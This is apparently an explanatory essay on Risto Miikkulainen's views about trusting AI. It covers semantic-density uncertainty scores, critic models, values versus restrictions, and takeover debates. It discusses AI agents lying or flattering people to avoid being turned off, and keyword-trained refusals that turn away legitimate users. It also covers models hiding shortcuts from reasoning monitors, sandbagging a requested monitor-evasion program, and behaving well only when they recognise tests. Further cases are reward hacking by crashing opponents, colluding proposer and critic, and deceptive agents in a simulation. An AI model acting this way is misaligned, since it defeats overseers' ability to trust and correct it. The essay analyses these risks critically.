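| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.791 (0.726) | 0.829 (0.801) | 0.775 (0.719) | 0.709 (0.704) |

They counted semantic density as best in 26 of the 28 cases. Deg, a method that measures agreement among the samples but ignores the model's probabilities, scored higher in the other two, where those probabilities were unreliable. Cognizant's *Quantifying uncertainty in LLMs with Semantic Density* (2025) slightly overstates the result by claiming higher scores across all datasets and models.

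Semantic density's lead is clear on three of the question sets and tiny on Natural Questions, where an AUROC of about 0.7 means that an incorrect answer outscores a correct one about three times in ten. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. This test is crude, but semantic density kept its lead when they made it stricter. The method worked nearly as well with four samples as with ten. It needs the model's probabilities, which some companies don't release.

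### When the answers agree and are wrong

Semantic density measures how closely a model's sampled answers agree in meaning. If they all mean the same thing, the score is 1, whether the answer is true or not. Suppose the model in the example had learned from faulty text that Sydney is the capital. It would answer "Sydney" nearly every time, and "Sydney" would score close to 1. Taking more samples would only repeat the mistake. The score can reveal ignorance that makes a model's answers vary, but not an error that the model makes consistently. A user who sees a high score also has less reason to check the answer.

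Other researchers have since tested semantic density under less favourable conditions. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods on five models, using 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They measured how well each method identified bad answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is ideal. Semantic density came first on the questions with one right answer, at 0.644. Its score fell to 0.392 where several answers were right, and to 0.427 when the researchers mixed vague questions with clear ones. With all three versions together it scored 0.379, behind several simpler methods.

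The formula explains the first drop. If a model knows five desert animals and is equally likely to name any of them, each correct answer scores only 0.6 when the comparison model treats the five as unrelated, and 0.2 when it treats them as contradictory. Vague questions cause the opposite problem, because the models almost never asked what the user meant. They could settle on one interpretation, answer it consistently, and so look confident.

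Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and ranked Deg and a closely related measure best overall. On trivia questions put to the small model Qwen3-1.7B, semantic density scored 0.697 and semantic entropy 0.699, practically a tie. On school mathematics problems, semantic density scored 0.461, which is indistinguishable from chance, but the model got almost all of those problems wrong and most other methods did no better.

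Their results also show that the score is not a probability. On the trivia questions, it differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 61 percentage points, compared with 41 to 74 points for the other methods. A semantic density of 0.8 therefore does not mean an 80 percent chance of being right, and a user would need to test any threshold on the specific model and task.

The newer work supports one part of the original argument. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that semantic entropy becomes less effective as answers get longer, because it ignores how similar the answers are within and between its groups. Qiu and Miikkulainen had criticised it for much the same reason. Semantic density is a reasonable way to rank short factual answers, but it is far from enough to certify that a model can detect when its answers are unreliable.

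### What an AI says about itself

Another possible ground for trust is the AI's own account of what it is doing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Fridman asked whether AI agents could evolve to tell people about their world. Miikkulainen thought it possible if evolution rewarded communication that helped people and agents achieve a common goal. But he thought it quite likely that the agents would also "learn to lie and fake", since cheating appears even among bacteria. They might say things just to make people feel good or to avoid being turned off. People would therefore have to understand the agents' internal representations much better before relying on what they said.

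The danger arises if the reward depends on how people respond to a message, because a false message that gets the desired response is rewarded as much as a true one. EVOTER's rules don't have this problem, because they produce the decision themselves. A language model's explanation is another output, which may not match how the model reached its answer.

Penalties can cause the same problem as rewards. Suppose developers penalise a language model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them, and anyone judging the model only by its reasoning could not tell which it had done.

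A model can give a false account without intending to deceive anyone. Miikkulainen was talking about evolved agents, but his concern about rewarded communication also applies to language models. Semantic density wouldn't help here either, since a model that gives the same false account every time would score highly.

### One AI checking another

Miikkulainen told AIM Research about a further safeguard. One AI suggests a decision, and another criticises it and tries to identify risks and biases, so that AI vets the answer before anyone acts on it.

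How much a critic AI helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the AI it checks. Suppose the first AI makes 100 bad proposals and the critic misses one in five, regardless of the cause, so 20 get through. Now suppose half of the bad proposals come from something false that both models learned. The critic misses all 50 of those and ten of the others, so 60 get through. Miikkulainen said in the same interview that sophisticated AI systems will probably all be built on models trained on humanity's written material, and will share common knowledge. They are likely to share some of that material's errors too. A critic trained on different data, or one that checks proposals against recorded outcomes, would be more useful than a second copy of the same model.

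The two systems could also learn the same bad habits. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Miikkulainen said that the most successful learning systems would be honest, but that some would probably find that they could reach their goals by bending the rules or cheating. Suppose developers train a proposer and a critic together, and reward both whenever the critic approves a proposal that then passes an automatic test. If the proposer finds a way to pass the test without doing the work, the critic also gets a reward for approving that proposal.

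A critic that was trained separately and had no stake in the proposal's success would have less reason to approve it. But if developers rewarded the critic only for finding faults, it might learn to object to sound proposals too.

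## Capable AI that chooses not to do harm

Developers of large language models work hard to stop the models from giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for building a bomb. Miikkulainen told AIM Research in October 2024 that he doesn't think this will be good in the long term. He would "much rather trust" an AI that can do such things, understands that it can, and "chooses not to do that".

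The preference fits what drew him to the field. In the same interview, he said that HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, made him want to build a machine that could be a companion, an assistant and an equal. HAL kills most of the crew in the film, and according to Cognizant's recruiting page, he recalled that HAL was destructive and wondered whether people could put such power to good use.

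### The argument

He gave the argument briefly, in conversation. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Training a model never to produce certain outputs doesn't teach it why they are harmful.
2. A model that understands the harm will cope better with unfamiliar situations than one that has only learned what to avoid.
3. Capable language models learn from nearly everything people have written, so they already contain a great deal of knowledge about human values and the consequences of actions.
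4. People can instil their own values in such a model, and it can act on them because it understands what they imply.

Miikkulainen did not state the second step, but without it he would have no reason to prefer understanding to a restriction that works. He described the fourth step as "a challenge" rather than something developers can already do.

The second step is plausible. Suppose developers train a model to refuse a thousand questions about poisons, and it learns to refuse any question that mentions poison. It will turn away a doctor treating a poisoned child, but may help someone who asks which garden plants would go unnoticed in a stew. A model that works out what each person could do with the answer has a chance of getting both cases right. But a better understanding of poisons would also make a model with bad aims better at poisoning people, so the second step is a reason for optimism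 only if the fourth succeeds.

### Inability and refusal

Miikkulainen contrasted an AI that people have prevented from doing harm with one that chooses not to. There are more possibilities than that:

| What prevents the harm | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Developers keep bomb-making material out of the training data | Someone teaches the model what it lacks |
| Outside block | A second program reads each answer and deletes dangerous ones | The answer takes a form the program doesn't recognise |
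| Trained refusal | Developers train the model to decline many examples of dangerous requests | A request doesn't resemble the examples |
| Refusal from values | The model works out that its answer could kill people, and declines for that reason | The values are wrong or too weak, or someone trains them away |

The fine-tuning he objected to mostly produces trained refusal. It changes how a model responds more than what it knows, and users have often obtained forbidden answers just by rewording the request. These models can already do harm and usually don't. If they fall short of his ideal, it is in their reasons for refusing, which are hard to observe. Developers would also have to instil values through some kind of training, so the last two rows are hard to separate clearly.

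### Knowing values and acting on them

The third step of the argument is only about knowledge. A con artist knows what honesty is and what the victim cares about, and uses that knowledge to commit the fraud. Miikkulainen came close to conceding that such knowledge doesn't ensure good behaviour when he said in the AIM Research interview that developers could specialise a broadly trained model as a mathematician, a programmer or "maybe even some bad actor", all on the same foundation of human experience. The values a model acts on therefore depend on how developers instil them, not on that foundation, and he didn't propose a method for instilling them.

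His group has worked on the related problem of getting language models to better distinguish what they know from what they don't. Cognizant AI Lab's May 2026 update describes ESMA, an evolutionary fine-tuning method for doing this. It could help with the self-knowledge he asks for, but an AI that knows exactly what it can do could still misuse its abilities.

Even values that do affect a model's behaviour can lead to the wrong kind of refusal. Suppose researchers want to test a safety monitor and ask a model to write a program that evades it, but the model has learned to regard such programs as harmful. The model could refuse openly, or it could deliberately write a poor program and hand it over without saying so.

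A model that handed over the poor program would closely fit Miikkulainen's description, because it would have the ability but hold back over something like an ethical objection to using it. But the researchers would be worse off than with a plain refusal, because they could mistake the program for the model's best work. His ideal therefore also needs to require that the AI decline openly.

### Telling a choice from a pretence

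A capable AI still has its dangerous abilities if its values fail. Anyone relying on those values therefore needs evidence that they are real, and good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a model is either sincere, and always refuses to do harm, or pretending, and refuses only when it recognises that someone is testing it. Let $q$ be the probability that a pretending model recognises any given test. After $n$ tests in which the model refused every time, the odds that it is sincere are

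$$\frac{P(\text{sincere} \mid n \text{ refusals})}{P(\text{pretending} \mid n \text{ refusals})} = \frac{P(\text{sincere})}{P(\text{pretending})} \times \frac{1}{q^n}$$

Fifty refusals multiply the odds that a model is sincere by almost 200 if a pretending model would recognise 90 percent of tests, but by only 1.05 if it would recognise 99.9 percent. If it would recognise every test, no amount of testing helps. An AI that understands its own powers and their consequences would probably also be good at recognising tests, so refusals are weakest as evidence for the systems Miikkulainen has in mind.

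The other option is to look inside the model, which is one of his reasons for wanting open models. He told AIM Research that scientists could then study whether models "actually understand the difference between right and wrong". That would be useful, but they would also need to find out whether this understanding controls what the models do.

Inability can be hard to verify too. A model that fails a test of dangerous skills may lack the skills or may be withholding them, and the result looks the same either way. This weakens the case for trusting a model on the grounds that it seems harmless. Limits outside the model don't have this problem. For example, an engineer can check that a controller has no connection to a valve without knowing the controller's values.

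### Combining values with restrictions

A defender of Miikkulainen's view can reasonably reply to these objections that useful and harmful abilities are often the same. A program that can find security flaws to repair them can also find them to break in, and nobody can remove one skill and keep the other. External restrictions depend on people foreseeing what to block, which gets harder as AI becomes more capable than they are. If developers relied on restrictions alone and those restrictions failed, they might be left with a very powerful system that had no reason of its own to hold back.

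This is a strong argument for working on values, but it gives no reason to drop restrictions in the meantime, and most restrictions are compatible with values. An AI chlorine controller could understand what an overdose does to people and be determined to avoid one, and the water utility could still set a hard limit on how much the pump can release. The limit does little harm unless an unusually high dose is the right one, and it protects people if the controller's judgement is bad. Similarly, banks require two signatures on large payments even when they trust both employees.

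The two approaches conflict only when a restriction works by keeping the AI ignorant. A model that has never learned how nerve agents work can't recognise that an innocent-looking order for chemicals is part of making one. But if anyone can download a model and retrain it, they can train away its values, so a missing ability may be the better protection. Miikkulainen's preference makes sense for a system that a responsible operator controls, but much less sense for one that the public can modify.

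### Programs that win by cheating

Instilled values would also have to survive optimisation, and researchers in Miikkulainen's field have long collected stories of programs that reached a goal in ways nobody wanted. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, he told one about students in his class who were building programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on a very large board. One team evolved a neural network to choose the moves, and it won the class tournament, mostly because the other teams' programs crashed. The network had learned to place a piece millions of squares away, and the opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent a board that large.

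He told this as an example of evolution finding solutions that people don't anticipate. Another of his examples turned out better. His team was evolving light schedules for growing basil and required at least six hours of darkness a day, because plants in nature have nights. The best schedules all had exactly six hours of darkness. When the team removed the requirement, they found that basil grew bigger and tasted better with the lights on 24 hours a day, which surprised the biologists as well.

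In both cases the search pushed towards whatever scored well. The basil team had imposed a restriction that turned out to be mistaken, while the students were missing one they needed. Nothing in the search distinguished these situations, because the difference was in what people wanted. This supports Miikkulainen's case for understanding. The evolved network had no understanding that it was cheating, but an AI that understood the purpose of a tournament could know that crashing an opponent's program isn't playing well. However, if its training rewarded only wins, knowing this would give it no reason to stop crashing opponents' programs.

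Miikkulainen expects some cheating to continue. His group simulated hyenas that band together to drive lions from a kill, a risky attack in which some animals hang back and join in only for the meal. They found that a hyena group could tolerate a few such cheaters and still function. Miikkulainen thought the same would probably be true of AI systems that learn autonomously. He even thought some cheating should be tolerated, because breaking a rule can lead to a better one. In the simulations, some hyenas simply ran at the lions and died, but their descendants included fast ones that stopped in time.

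The analogy fails when one cheater can do a lot of damage. A hyena that hangs back leaves the others with less meat, while a single AI with access to a hospital's records could do harm that no number of honest systems could undo. Cheaters also may not stay in the minority. If a company runs a million copies of a model that would cheat in a certain situation, nearly all the copies would cheat. Fridman raised the possibility of millions of identical systems and suggested that variety would be better. Miikkulainen agreed, calling diversity the "bread and butter" of evolution, though he added that it can be destructive.

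His group has since seen such behaviour in language models. In TerraLingua, a study in Cognizant AI Lab's May 2026 update, language-model agents sharing an environment with limited resources cooperated and competed, and some used "deceptive tactics" to gain an advantage. This supports what he said in 2021. It is also evidence against relying on broad training data, because such agents run on models trained on the human writing that he expects to teach them right from wrong.

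### His outlook since 2019

Miikkulainen has remained optimistic about AI, but his reasons have changed. In 2019, he and his colleagues called it a "common misconception" that AI is uncontrollable and will eventually take over. They argued that humans would develop AI to serve people and would guide each stage. But developers' good intentions don't guarantee that they can control AI. The students also built their tic-tac-toe player for their own purposes, and they didn't know how it would win.

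The same paper recommended leaving AI made by the general public unregulated until rules became "absolutely necessary". The authors admitted that development could "run amok", but they thought that Facebook and YouTube would never have encouraged so much creativity under the rules for traditional media. They were firmer about competition, and didn't want a company to use its dominance of another market to force its AI on people. Their example was Microsoft, which bundled its browser with Windows in the 1990s. In their account, innovation in browsers then stopped for several years.

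Waiting to regulate is reasonable when harm appears gradually and people can repair it, but it is a bad policy when harm is sudden or permanent. A takeover would be both, so the paper's policy on regulation depends on its claim that takeover is a misconception.

Speaking for himself on the Lex Fridman Podcast in April 2021, Miikkulainen said he hoped that AI would reach human level or beyond. He described it as a tool, like cars or language, and said people would always be "in a position of limiting what it can or cannot do". He allowed that AI might become an entity of its own that didn't care about people, but only in the far future.

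Three years later, he said he would rather not rely on limits. He didn't explain the change, and it may be smaller than it seems. In 2021 he was talking about people's general control over a tool they build, and in 2024 about training language models never to give certain answers. Someone could consistently want firm limits on what an AI can access but few on the knowledge it contains. Still, in 2024 he put much less emphasis on the control that had reassured him in 2021.

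Miikkulainen's best-known line from the AIM Research interview, that an optimist can't be naive, came in reply to a question about companies firing scientists who worked on responsible AI, not a question about takeover. He said that business interests and developers' wishes sometimes clash, and that sometimes people leave and sometimes the company changes its policy. He expected this to continue, with checks and balances on all sides.

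Miikkulainen said little about misuse, except that bad actors will use AI as they use any other technology. That comparison understates the problem because a capable AI can supply the skill that most tools require of their users, so more people could do serious damage.

His view on regulation had also changed. He now thought "some regulation" was needed, and noted that companies had been pushing for it themselves. He saw no need for governments to promote socially useful projects, because researchers were already starting them, but he was open to requiring companies that behave badly to contribute to such projects.

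Openness was more important to him. He wanted the code, the data and all other information about some leading models to be available, so that scientists could study current systems rather than ones from five years earlier. He thought companies could keep other models closed. He said Meta's Llama was quite a bit more open than some other models, and pointed to an effort by academics to pool resources and train a model that any scientist could study.

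The openness he asks for is hard to reconcile with his preference for capable AI that chooses not to do harm. If a model's weights are published, scientists can examine its values, but anyone can also retrain the model to remove those values. Giving vetted researchers full access through a consortium would serve most of his scientific purposes without that risk, though it would be less open than he asked for.

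He also wants responsible AI to mean more than avoiding harm. He said it began as a narrow concern with biased systems, but that AI could become "an engine for promoting equality" because it can take in more information than people and is often more objective. He also mentioned better medical diagnosis and more efficient food distribution as benefits. An AI could well treat two similar applicants more consistently than two tired officials would. But people disagree about whether equality means the same treatment or the same results, and an AI that promotes one will sometimes work against the other, so the people who set its objectives would have to choose between them.

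In 2025 and 2026 he talked mostly about what more creative AI could do. According to Cognizant AI Lab's June 2025 update, his conversation with Hrvoje Kukina covered alignment, applications and opportunities. In *Evolving Minds* he discussed unexpected discoveries in areas from farming to the design of new AI systems, and how evolutionary computation might help explain the origins of intelligence and language. On Eye on A.I. in 2026 he described evolved solutions that no human designer would have anticipated. The conversation also covered a system from Sakana AI that designed its own experiments and wrote a paper that a major conference accepted. One of his examples of real-world influence was Iceland, where the government followed some recommendations from his group's pandemic system.

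In *Introducing Neuroevolution*, a November 2025 Cognizant post, Miikkulainen goes further and looks forward to intelligence that keeps growing after training ends. That makes his 2024 ideal harder to achieve. Even if developers could confirm that an AI had good values, they would have confirmed it only for the version they tested, and a system that keeps evolving new behaviour could lose those values later.

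Other prominent researchers are much more alarmed. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that AI could take over. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, has said since 2023 that superintelligence is closer than he used to expect and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

Miikkulainen's remarks about takeover date from 2019 and 2021, when AI was far less capable, and they are not replies to these warnings. He has also described a mechanism that worries many of the people who give such warnings. Training rewards a model for a high score, which is not the same as helping people, so the model may learn to game the grading. The tic-tac-toe network did this on a small scale, though Miikkulainen told the story as an example of creativity. The same problem applies to instilling values, because developers would have to reward behaviour that looks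 good to the model's graders, and the model might learn to produce that behaviour without adopting the values.
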